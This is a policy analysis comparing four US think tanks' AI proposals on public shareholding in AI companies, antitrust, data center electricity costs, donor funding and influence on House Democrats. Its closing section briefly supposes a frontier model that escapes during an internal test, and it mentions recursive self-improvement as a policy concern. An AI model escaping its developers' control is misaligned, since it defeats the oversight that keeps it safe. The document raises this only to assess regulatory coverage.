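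Wilkins and Tucker care more about the voting rights that come with public shareholding than about the income. Voters can't elect OpenAI's board or decide whether a chatbot should favour accuracy over keeping people engaged, but public shareholders could vote on company policy and appoint directors.

Sanders's bill would give the government half of each class of shares, including any that give founders extra votes. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares, appoint as many directors as they allowed, and pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue directors for putting those goals ahead of profit.

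The bill contains several protections against corruption. Commissioners and their spouses could not own shares in the companies or sit on their boards, and nobody who had worked for one in the previous two years could become a commissioner. The president would choose each commissioner from a list written by the Senate majority leader or the House speaker, and no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

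As further protections, Wilkins and Tucker propose that Congress oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulations, and that campaign finance and court reform limit companies' influence on politicians. They admit that the US government might still misuse its shares. Centrists might always side with management, and a MAGA government might use board seats to enrich the president's family.

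Neither set of protections is very strong against a determined president. CAP proposes letting Congress overrule the government's votes, but the president could veto any attempt to do so. The bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Federal Trade Commission's statute has the same wording, but Trump still removed two of the commission's Democratic members in March 2025.

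Wilkins and Tucker still oppose waiting for a better government. They cite the precedent of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which began in 1932 under Herbert Hoover and which Franklin Roosevelt greatly expanded. They expect a future administration to inherit Trump's stakes and use them for other purposes, and note that the companies have warned investors of this. But a later president could likewise inherit a fund that Democrats had built.

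### Whether a small stake would change a model

A 5 percent stake would probably not change how a company trains or releases a model. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't normally choose training data or release dates. A shareholder with 5 percent would also lose any vote if all the other shareholders opposed it.

Wilkins and Tucker's best American example is US Steel, which the administration forced to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois. But the government's power over US Steel came from a "golden share", a special share with a veto over certain decisions. The government's stake in Intel is much larger, but *Wind of change*, by betterthanrandom, describes it as a passive holding with no board seats.

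They also cite Norway's wealth fund, which votes to limit executive pay and is instructed to push more than 7,000 companies towards net-zero emissions by 2050. These examples show only what the fund asks for. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) finds that Norway's large stakes in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener. It adds that ownership can influence the government too. If Nvidia's value doubled, so would the value of a US fund's stake in it, and the fund's managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips at home and abroad, while the same government decides which chips Nvidia may export.

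If a company were about to release a model whose safeguards failed in one attempt in fifty, a public director could see the test results before launch and object, which most officials cannot do today. The other directors could still outvote that director. If public directors held half the seats, as under Sanders's bill, they could block the launch, provided that the decision came to the board. A golden share with a veto over model releases would let the government block the launch even if it owned almost nothing else. That veto would amount to a licensing power, which Congress could create by statute without the government owning any shares. CAP's worry about a president favouring friendly companies would apply in full to such a power.

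The American Action Forum warns that a government representative on every AI company's board could weaken competition. The Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. Sanders's bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals. The ban on coordination could also hinder safety efforts. If three companies were racing to release risky models, the commission might want all three to wait, and a court could treat that as coordination.

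### Roosevelt's antitrust framework

Two years before the essay on public ownership, Roosevelt published a plan to limit the same companies' power through competition law. Ahuja (2024), in *Promoting Innovation Ecosystems in Antitrust*, argues that American judges pay too much attention to whether a ruling would reduce a company's incentive to invent. They usually conclude that inventors must be free to profit, so they leave the company alone. Ahuja wants them to also consider whether other companies can get what they need to invent. In AI, that includes cloud computing, advanced chips, skilled researchers, large datasets and existing models to build on.

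Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI shows why the question matters. The deal gave Microsoft first rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology. Ordinary merger review could miss such a deal because a minority investment may not transfer control, and courts don't usually treat an exclusive licence as an abuse. Under Ahuja's test, a court would take six steps:

1. List what companies need in order to innovate in the field.
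2. Ask whether the thing in dispute is especially important, or has good substitutes.
3. Check whether many companies can get it.
4. Ask whether the deal or conduct would reduce their access.
5. Weigh any benefit from letting the two partners work more closely together.
6. Make sure that opening access would not unduly weaken the incentive to invent.

A court that found harm could require the owner to license the technology, make products work together or separate parts of its business. Ahuja also suggests treating the leading models as essential facilities, which a dominant owner may have to share. The European Union's version requires sharing if a refusal would prevent a new product and shut out competition in a separate market, and if the owner has no justification for refusing.

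The sixth step is the hardest. Ahuja argues that the returns on innovation are too uncertain to calculate precisely, and concedes that good tools for measuring access don't exist yet. Judges would therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgment about both.

The framework also predates AI companies' decisions to withhold models for safety reasons. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organizations in 2026, and under Ahuja's third and fourth steps, this reduced access to an important technology would count against the company. The European rule's exception for justified refusals could protect Anthropic, but a court would need to decide whether the danger was real or an excuse to favour some customers. Judges would probably need advice from an agency that had tested the model.

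Public ownership would complicate Ahuja's approach. If the government owned half of several AI companies, its antitrust lawyers would be suing businesses whose profits paid for citizens' benefits. Wilkins and Tucker don't discuss this conflict. They hope equity stakes can improve on slow tools, including antitrust cases.

### PPI's plan to spread AI

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) thinks that too few industries benefit from AI. Michael Mandel, its chief economist, said in an interview that productivity was growing rapidly in the information sector but barely growing in the physical sector. In PPI's paper on robots, Levin reports that output per hour in construction fell 8 percent over 20 years, while it rose 40 percent across businesses outside farming. Construction prices rose 117 percent between 2005 and 2025, twice as fast as prices overall.

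Levin's tax credit for adopting robots would go to small and medium-sized companies and would be refundable, so a builder who owed little tax could receive cash. It would focus on companies that rent robots for housing or for crops such as berries, because many small firms can't afford to buy them. Levin also wants Congress to restore federal research funding to its pre-2025 level and raise it with inflation.

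In another paper, PPI urges states and cities to invest in AI data centers, AI applications and worker training. Their investment spending rose by only 15 percent after inflation between 2005 and 2025, compared with 87 percent for federal spending outside defense. PPI's model is China, where local governments put large sums into chips, electric vehicles and robots, but it doesn't want states and cities to take on similar debt. Chinese local governments and their financing companies borrowed more than $2 trillion in 2024 and 2025.

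PPI is warier of public bodies that compete with private companies. It opposed a plan for New York City to build its own broadband network, arguing that nearly every address already had several providers. Ahuja mentions a proposal for a nonprofit government cloud for AI start-ups, and PPI might object to it on similar grounds. The case for a public cloud would be stronger than the case for public broadband if start-ups couldn't get enough affordable computing power.

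PPI also criticizes the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which makes Apple and Google open their phone systems to rivals. The law often requires them to share features for free, which PPI says weakens the incentive to develop new ones. PPI prefers Japan's newer law, under which companies can charge for access and refuse requests that would expose private data.

PPI's position is closer to Ahuja's than it sounds, since Ahuja also wants owners to earn a fair return when they share a technology. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give the risk of discouraging investment. PPI takes this risk seriously and points to features that Apple has delayed in Europe, while Ahuja thinks judges should be sceptical of companies that cite it.

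### Third Way's idea of competition

Third Way uses "competition" mostly to mean that new companies can enter the market. Sexton opposed licensing for that reason in the 2025 agenda, which also rejected limits on open-source AI. The "advance" part of the agenda would remove Trump-era tariffs on innovative products and their components. Under "implement", the government would buy robots and AI-enabled weapons.

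The 2026 demand that pre-release review be "pro-competitive" follows from the same idea. Review takes time and staff, and small developers have less of both to spare. Companies that can afford to train frontier models are rarely small, so the condition would matter more if officials extended review to cheaper models because of their capabilities.

Ahuja's concern would remain even if the review cost nothing, because a start-up could pass every safety test and still be unable to get chips or cloud computing on fair terms. Third Way's agenda would increase the supply of energy and land for data centers, but it barely addresses who controls the computing power inside them.

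### Data centers and electricity bills

Many communities are campaigning against data centers, and some politicians want a moratorium on building them. Hsie and Whittaker (2026) oppose a moratorium in *Electricity Affordability in the Age of AI*, written for Third Way. They argue that it would give China an advantage and would not stop electricity prices from rising, because old power lines, inflation and natural disasters also raise them.

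Hsie and Whittaker want faster permits, more power of every kind and rules that make data centers pay their fair share of grid costs. They think a uniform federal rule is impractical because electricity markets differ so much between states. They would also exempt projects already in development from new requirements. US companies are expected to invest at least $500 billion a year, so those exemptions could cover a large part of that investment and leave households paying the grid costs.

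The Center for American Progress's *A Plan for American Electricity Affordability* is more specific and would cover all data centers. A new data center would pay upfront for the power plants and grid upgrades it required. Data centers would also form a separate class of customers and pay at least their share of the whole system's running costs. For example, if they used 20 percent of the electricity in a system that cost $10 billion a year, they would pay at least $2 billion. Congress would also tax their electricity use, with a higher rate for power they generated on site by burning fuel.

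The higher rate is meant to keep data centers on the grid. About a third of those under development would have their own power, mostly from gas. CAP estimates that these could burn around 18 percent as much gas as the power sector did in 2025, which would raise heating bills for people whose electricity came from elsewhere. Third Way encourages data centers to bring their own generation if it adds supply to the grid, so the two institutes disagree more about federal rules than about new power plants.

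Third Way wants one national standard for frontier models but room for local differences on electricity. CAP partly reverses these positions, favoring a national rule on electricity while leaving states free to go further on frontier models. In both cases CAP treats national rules as minimums, since states could still charge data centers more than its proposed connection fee requires.

PPI's writers are optimistic about data centers to different degrees. Mandel compares building them to laying railway tracks and expects companies that need very fast responses from AI, such as operators of self-driving vehicles, to move near them. Bruno Manno accepts that the country needs data centers but warns that they don't create many long-term jobs. In Virginia, most of the employment came from construction. Manno's evidence is firmer because it describes existing jobs, while Mandel is predicting where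 companies will move.

Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute suggested in The Nation that public directors could push data centers to switch from gas to renewable power. They also saw the local protests as a chance for parties to explain how they would use public shares.

The table lists what each institute wants the government to do. We found no position on public shares in AI companies from CAP, Third Way or PPI.

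| Institute | Build or subsidize | Competition | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt | Public shareholding in AI companies | Wider access to chips, cloud computing and models | Renewable power, with public directors voting for it |
| CAP | Clean energy and power lines | A monopoly tax, suggested in 2023 | Full-cost fees and a tax on electricity use |
| Third Way | Energy, research and government purchases of robots | Rules that new companies can afford | No moratorium; a fair share of costs; exemptions for existing projects |
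| PPI | Research, credits for renting robots, state and local investment | Narrow platform rules, with payment for access | More building, on terms that communities accept |

The Center for American Progress's list of AI publications from June to October 2026 includes nothing devoted to chips, but it does include a June report on the national debt whose title is a warning against counting on AI to fix the problem.

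### Whether faster adoption shares the gains

Third Way and PPI expect people to benefit as AI spreads. Some benefits, such as free chatbots, spread without any policy. Levin admits that AI "has yet to show clear effects on productivity or labor markets" in the physical industries, so the cheaper homes and food that PPI hopes for are still a forecast.

Suppose a builder pays five bricklayers $350,000 a year in total, and could instead rent the bricklaying machine in Levin's paper and hire its supervisor for $250,000. If builders compete, most of the $100,000 saved might go to home buyers through lower prices; otherwise, the builder keeps it. If only one company makes the machine, it can raise the rent to take most of the saving, and a tax credit for renting would let it charge even more. The four bricklayers no longer needed get nothing unless a union contract or a public program provides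 for them.

Levin's most encouraging example of higher pay is First Solar's newest factory in Louisiana, which uses AI to spot defects. Average compensation there is about $90,000, close to triple the area's income per person. But income per person also counts children and retired people, so the comparison exaggerates the gain. The new factory would also have brought jobs to the area without AI.

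So far, much of the financial gain has gone to shareholders. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, according to the Congressional Research Service. People who own few or no shares benefit little when those companies grow. In the 2025 agenda, Sexton calls for AI jobs to reach beyond a handful of technology hubs but doesn't name a program to achieve this.

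The Center for American Progress reports that actual and expected demand from data centers added more than $9 billion to the price of securing enough power for the mid-Atlantic states in 2025–2026. Customers there paid higher bills whether or not they used AI.

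## Funders, party ties and influence on Congress

The four institutes' proposals can become law only if someone in Congress takes them up. An institute can make that more likely by sending staff into government, placing fellows in congressional offices, testifying at hearings or getting its ideas into a bill.

### Staff, bills and hearings

The Roosevelt Institute has tried to influence who works in Democratic administrations. Blue Tent's *Roosevelt Institute*, a profile for progressive donors, reports that in 2016 it drew up a long list of candidates for jobs in a Hillary Clinton administration, on the principle that "personnel is policy". In 2020 its then president, Felicia Wong, advised Joe Biden's transition team. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists Rohit Chopra, who served on the Federal Trade Commission and then ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau,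 as a Roosevelt fellow. People also move from government to Roosevelt. Its current president, Elizabeth Wilkins, was a White House policy adviser and started out as an organizer for a service workers' union, according to InfluenceWatch's *Roosevelt Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog.

The Center for American Progress (CAP) had a similar reputation under Biden. In a 2021 headline cited by Ballotpedia, Politico called it the most influential think tank of the era.

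Blue Tent cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, which would make large companies answer to workers and communities as well as shareholders, as an example of Roosevelt's influence on legislation. Congress never passed the bill, but Wilkins's 2025 proposal for federal charters for AI companies takes the same approach.

On AI, ideas have sometimes moved from Congress to the think tanks. Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on public shareholding a month before Wilkins and Tucker backed the idea. Holtzman's article for the Progressive Policy Institute on labor statistics begins with a six-month-old statement in which senators from both parties asked for better data on AI. In such cases a think tank can add arguments and cost estimates, but it can hardly take credit for the idea.

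PPI has also testified at legislative hearings in defense of large technology companies, according to *Working the Refs*, a 2021 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of the industry. A search found no testimony on frontier models by any of the four think tanks.

### PPI's fellow in Don Beyer's office

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) placed Astri Kimball Van Dyke in Representative Don Beyer's office on 27 August 2026. Van Dyke spent 12 years at Google, most recently leading its global competition policy team, and before that was a deputy counsel to Biden when he was vice president. Beyer has been studying for a degree in machine learning while in Congress. PPI already had fellows with the New Democrat Coalition and the Blue Dog Coalition, two groups of moderate House Democrats.

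PPI says it is the first think tank to embed an AI policy fellow in a congressional office. That may be right, but other nonprofits also place fellows in congressional offices. TechCongress's *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists technologists in the offices of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican.

In the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the practice because fellows from the Horizon Institute, another nonprofit, worked on policies in which their funder had an interest. The same objection could apply to PPI, since OpenAI had named it as the recipient of a research grant ten days before the Beyer announcement.

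Van Dyke's own background matters most for competition policy. If Beyer had to decide whether dominant companies should share their models and cloud computing with rivals, as Ahuja proposed for Roosevelt, Google would have a lot at stake. PPI has opposed breaking up the largest technology companies, and its announcement mentions no limits on what Van Dyke may work on. Former industry staff don't all favor light rules, though. Adam Conner, who wants Congress to regulate frontier models, was once a public policy manager at Facebook, according to LittleSis.

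Beyer and PPI have disagreed about state AI laws. In a 2025 brief, PPI asked Congress to pause them for three years without first passing a federal rule. When the White House proposed overriding them in March 2026, Beyer said that "states must retain the ability" to protect the public until federal action makes AI safe, Common Dreams reported. A fellow in Beyer's office would normally have to follow his position, but PPI gains a well-informed colleague there and a chance to argue its case.

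That access has become more valuable since August. Lau and colleagues report that in November Beyer became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to help write AI bills. The caucus also plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. The same month, Beyer helped release an outline of the SAFE AI Act, one of the stricter proposals for frontier developers. Neither project has any public link to Van Dyke.

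PPI's views fit more naturally with those of the New Democrats. In July 2025, a month after PPI's brief, the coalition published an innovation agenda, and Axios (2025) interviewed one of its members, Sam Liccardo of California. He had just brought first-term members of both parties together with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to discuss flexible regulation and a federal standard that would override state laws. PPI may have helped persuade the coalition, but Altman argued for these policies in person.

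### Who pays for the institutes

American nonprofit think tanks don't have to publicly disclose their donors. But private foundations must list the grants they make, so the public record shows much more about foundation funding than about donations from wealthy individuals or companies.

| Institute | Largest or latest named funders | Technology companies | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Ford Foundation: $300,000 (December 2024) and $1.9 million (May 2025) | No names since early 2025; all corporations together gave under 2.2 percent in 2025 | 2.1 percent in 2025 |
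| Roosevelt | Hewlett Foundation: $8.9 million (2020–2024); MacArthur Foundation: $1 million (2024); Ford Foundation: $500,000 (April 2025) | None found | None found |
| Third Way | Third Way Institute: $84.3 million; Breakthrough Energy Foundation: $2.1 million (both 2020–2024) | None found | None found |
| PPI | Walton Family Foundation: $1.7 million (2020–2024) | Google, Facebook and Amazon (between 2015 and 2021, amounts not published); OpenAI (2026, a share of $1 million) | None found |

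The Center for American Progress gives the clearest breakdown of its funding but no longer names its donors. It reports that 95.7 percent of its contributions in 2025 came from individuals and foundations. Early that year it stopped publishing its donor list, saying that the Trump administration was targeting its opponents and that the list would return under a government that respected the law. The fear is reasonable, but an AI company could now be among the donors without the public knowing. In 2019, when the center still named everyone who gave $5,000 or more, it did not let corporate donors stay anonymous.

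CAP is also the only one of the four with published figures for union money. Its lobbying arm, CAP Action, got 7 percent of its 2025 contributions from unions and none from corporations, according to *Our Supporters*. The larger of the Ford Foundation's two grants to CAP was partly for work on disability. The smaller was for general support, with technology as one of seven listed topics.

Roosevelt relies heavily on the Hewlett Foundation, which gave about 43 percent of the $20.8 million in grants recorded between 2020 and 2024 in Grantable's *The Roosevelt Institute*, a summary of tax filings. The largest gifts were for general running costs, including 2024 gifts from Hewlett and MacArthur that Granted AI lists. In 2021 the Hewlett Foundation's *Roosevelt Institute* described a $2.3 million grant as support for an agenda against "concentrated wealth and power". Hewlett later paid for a Roosevelt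 fellowship program meant to advance a "post-neoliberal future", according to the foundation. Ford's April 2025 grant was for work on disability and economic inequality, according to the Ford Foundation's *Roosevelt Institute*.

Third Way's filings reveal very little about its original donors. Grantable's profile of Third Way shows $88.4 million in grants over the same five years, but 95 percent came from the Third Way Institute, a sister organization that shares its employees and collects its online donations. In 2023 the institute passed on $19.8 million of the $20.4 million it spent, according to InfluenceWatch's *Third Way Institute*. Most of the original donors give to the institute rather than directly to Third Way. Shaw (2025), in *Think Tank Funded by Elites and Corporations*, wrote that they include wealthy investors and noted that Third Way had just advised Democrats to rely less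 on small donors. The largest outside funder on record, the Breakthrough Energy Foundation, is part of Bill Gates's clean energy network.

PPI's parent organization is the Third Way Foundation, which is unrelated to Third Way. Grantable's *The Third Way Foundation Inc* lists $5.3 million in grants to the foundation between 2020 and 2024. PPI took in $3.1 million in 2018, according to InfluenceWatch. If its income stayed at that level, the recorded grants would account for about a third of it.

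None of the funders named in these records is known mainly for AI safety, even though Third Way demands mandatory review of frontier models, the kind of policy AI safety funders support. Because so many donors are unnamed, this is far from proof that no such funder gave.

### Whether the money explains the positions

The Tech Transparency Project makes the most direct accusation against PPI. It counted PPI among 58 groups that had taken money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon. It wrote that many of these groups give the companies "reliable cover", and mentioned that PPI had criticized a House antitrust report on the largest technology companies. Its database relied on the companies' own disclosures and gave no amounts for PPI.

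The Intercept made a similar argument about climate policy in *Exxon Mobil Is Funding Centrist Democratic Think Tank, Disclosures Reveal* (2019), which reported a $50,000 gift from Exxon Mobil to PPI in 2018 and observed that oil companies and centrist Democrats had begun to sound alike. The gift was about 1.6 percent of PPI's contributions that year. PPI would probably have survived without it, but a small gift can still matter if an institute hopes for a larger one.

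Companies also look for institutes that already agree with them. PPI favored business-friendly policies in 1989, nine years before Google existed. The OpenAI grant can't explain PPI's call for a moratorium either, because PPI published that brief 14 months before the award. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* reports that more than 400 people and organizations responded to its call for proposals. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, named the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among the other winners. Progressive Policy Institute's *PPI in Semafor* (2026) reports that 14 projects share $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, an average of about $71,000 each in cash. The grant may still affect whether PPI is comfortable criticizing OpenAI next year.

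Critics had stronger evidence in a case about CAP, because they could compare two versions of a statement. The Human Rights Foundation reports that CAP dropped a call for specific penalties against Saudi Arabia, and that the published version only recommended that Washington "take additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally, was one of CAP's top donors. The foundation leaves open whether this was a coincidence. CAP now says it takes no money from undemocratic governments, bars foreign governments and corporations from funding specific research, and works independently of donors' interests. No similar statement from the other three turned up, and nobody has published early drafts of any of the four institutes' AI papers.

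Even drafts would not reveal all donor influence. A researcher may avoid a subject that would annoy a donor, and an institute may hire people whose views donors already like. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, calls these problems self-censorship and perspective filtering. It wants Congress to make nonprofits that try to influence policy disclose every corporate and government donor above $10,000. Such a law would show which AI companies fund CAP and how much PPI gets from Google, if anything. It would reveal little about the funding of Roosevelt, whose known money comes from foundations, and it would miss rich individuals. To cover Third Way, the law would also have to trace money through sister organizations.

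### The House Democrats' commission

House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in late 2025, with Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on two committees that handle technology, are also members. In June 2026 the commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* rejected the Great American AI Act draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu promised the commission's own framework by the end of the year, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. No published framework had been found by 5 December, so any evidence of the four institutes' influence has to come from what the commission's members and their colleagues have said.

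On state laws, House Democrats sound more like CAP than PPI. When Jeffries announced the commission, Pallone wanted to learn from the states "rather than blanket moratoriums", according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren). The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) then urged the commission to oppose any federal override of state AI laws. It also sought stronger bargaining rights and union representatives on the commission's panels, which is close to Roosevelt's program. But the caucus cites three opinion polls and no think tank, and unions have wanted those rights for decades.

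Gottheimer, whose bill with Mike Lawler would require a review before release, comes closest to Third Way.

Campaign donors may have more influence over the commission than any of the four think tanks. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reports that advocacy groups complained to Jeffries in January that the commission's leaders had deep ties to the largest technology companies. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites a finding by the news site The Lever that all five members had received outsized support from AI-linked political committees, executives and investors. The support comes from rival sides. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, endorsed Gottheimer without spending money on him. Public First Action, which supports state AI laws and received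 $40 million from Anthropic this year, spent money supporting Foushee.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, 25 times the cash in OpenAI's grant program for think tanks and researchers. Brockman has since said they have no plans to give more.

### Plans for January

Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (August 2026) reported that Democrats had only one-off AI proposals, mostly from the party's left, which the wider caucus had not taken up. When Senator Ed Markey was asked in May what Democrats would do differently with control of Congress, he said they would hold hearings. Mint's *Barack Obama urges Democrats to develop a clear public AI safety plan* reported that Obama told Hakeem Jeffries at a September fundraiser that AI should be central to the party's agenda and that Democrats should publish a framework.

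Congressional Democrats still have to settle who will write AI legislation. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI and then lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. A single panel would give think tanks one place to take a complete plan, while separate committees would suit PPI's work on labor data or CAP's on electricity.

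Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act shows the clearest traces of the institutes' ideas. It would override only weaker state laws, as CAP wanted. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, which Third Way's Sexton had warned about in May. But neither idea was unique to one institute. Unions and campaign groups had also asked for a federal floor, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September made self-improving AI front-page news. Trahan does not appear to have publicly credited CAP or Third Way.

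Other groups are competing to influence the same lawmakers. Lau and colleagues mention two with proposals for the new Congress. The Tech Oversight Project wants hearings with technology executives, and the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt catastrophically risky models.

### The former officials' forum

A third newcomer is closer to the four institutes in outlook. On 17 July, Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) reported that former officials from both administrations were starting the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a center-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. The group planned to hold listening sessions around the country and, from the autumn, have its fellows brief lawmakers. A council of former senior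 officials would advise the fellows.

After the November elections, Roark set out the forum's priorities, which are safe and accountable AI, infrastructure that benefits the communities around it, and an economy in which workers share the gains. In *It's Time for a Better Vision for American AI Leadership*, Roark argues that voters have rejected Trump's approach and notes that they favored tighter limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

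Much of this resembles what one or another of the four has proposed. Roark wants a national floor of protections against scams, manipulation and discriminatory automated decisions, as CAP does, and faster permits for power and data infrastructure, as Third Way does. Roark would give workers a say in how employers introduce AI, which is Roosevelt's main theme. Workers would also get "new pathways to ownership and wealth-building", though Roark doesn't mention public shares in AI companies. Like CAP and Third Way, Roark wants better unemployment insurance or retraining for people who lose their jobs.

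Roark is vaguer about frontier models. Developers would have to show that their systems meet rigorous standards before anyone uses them "in sensitive settings". Those settings might include hospitals and power companies, so the rule resembles the approval for high-risk uses that CAP suggested in 2023. It would not clearly cover a model that a developer releases to the public, or one that escapes during an internal test. Roark asks Congress to pay for the expertise to spot new risks, but doesn't say which agency should have it or whether that agency could stop a release.
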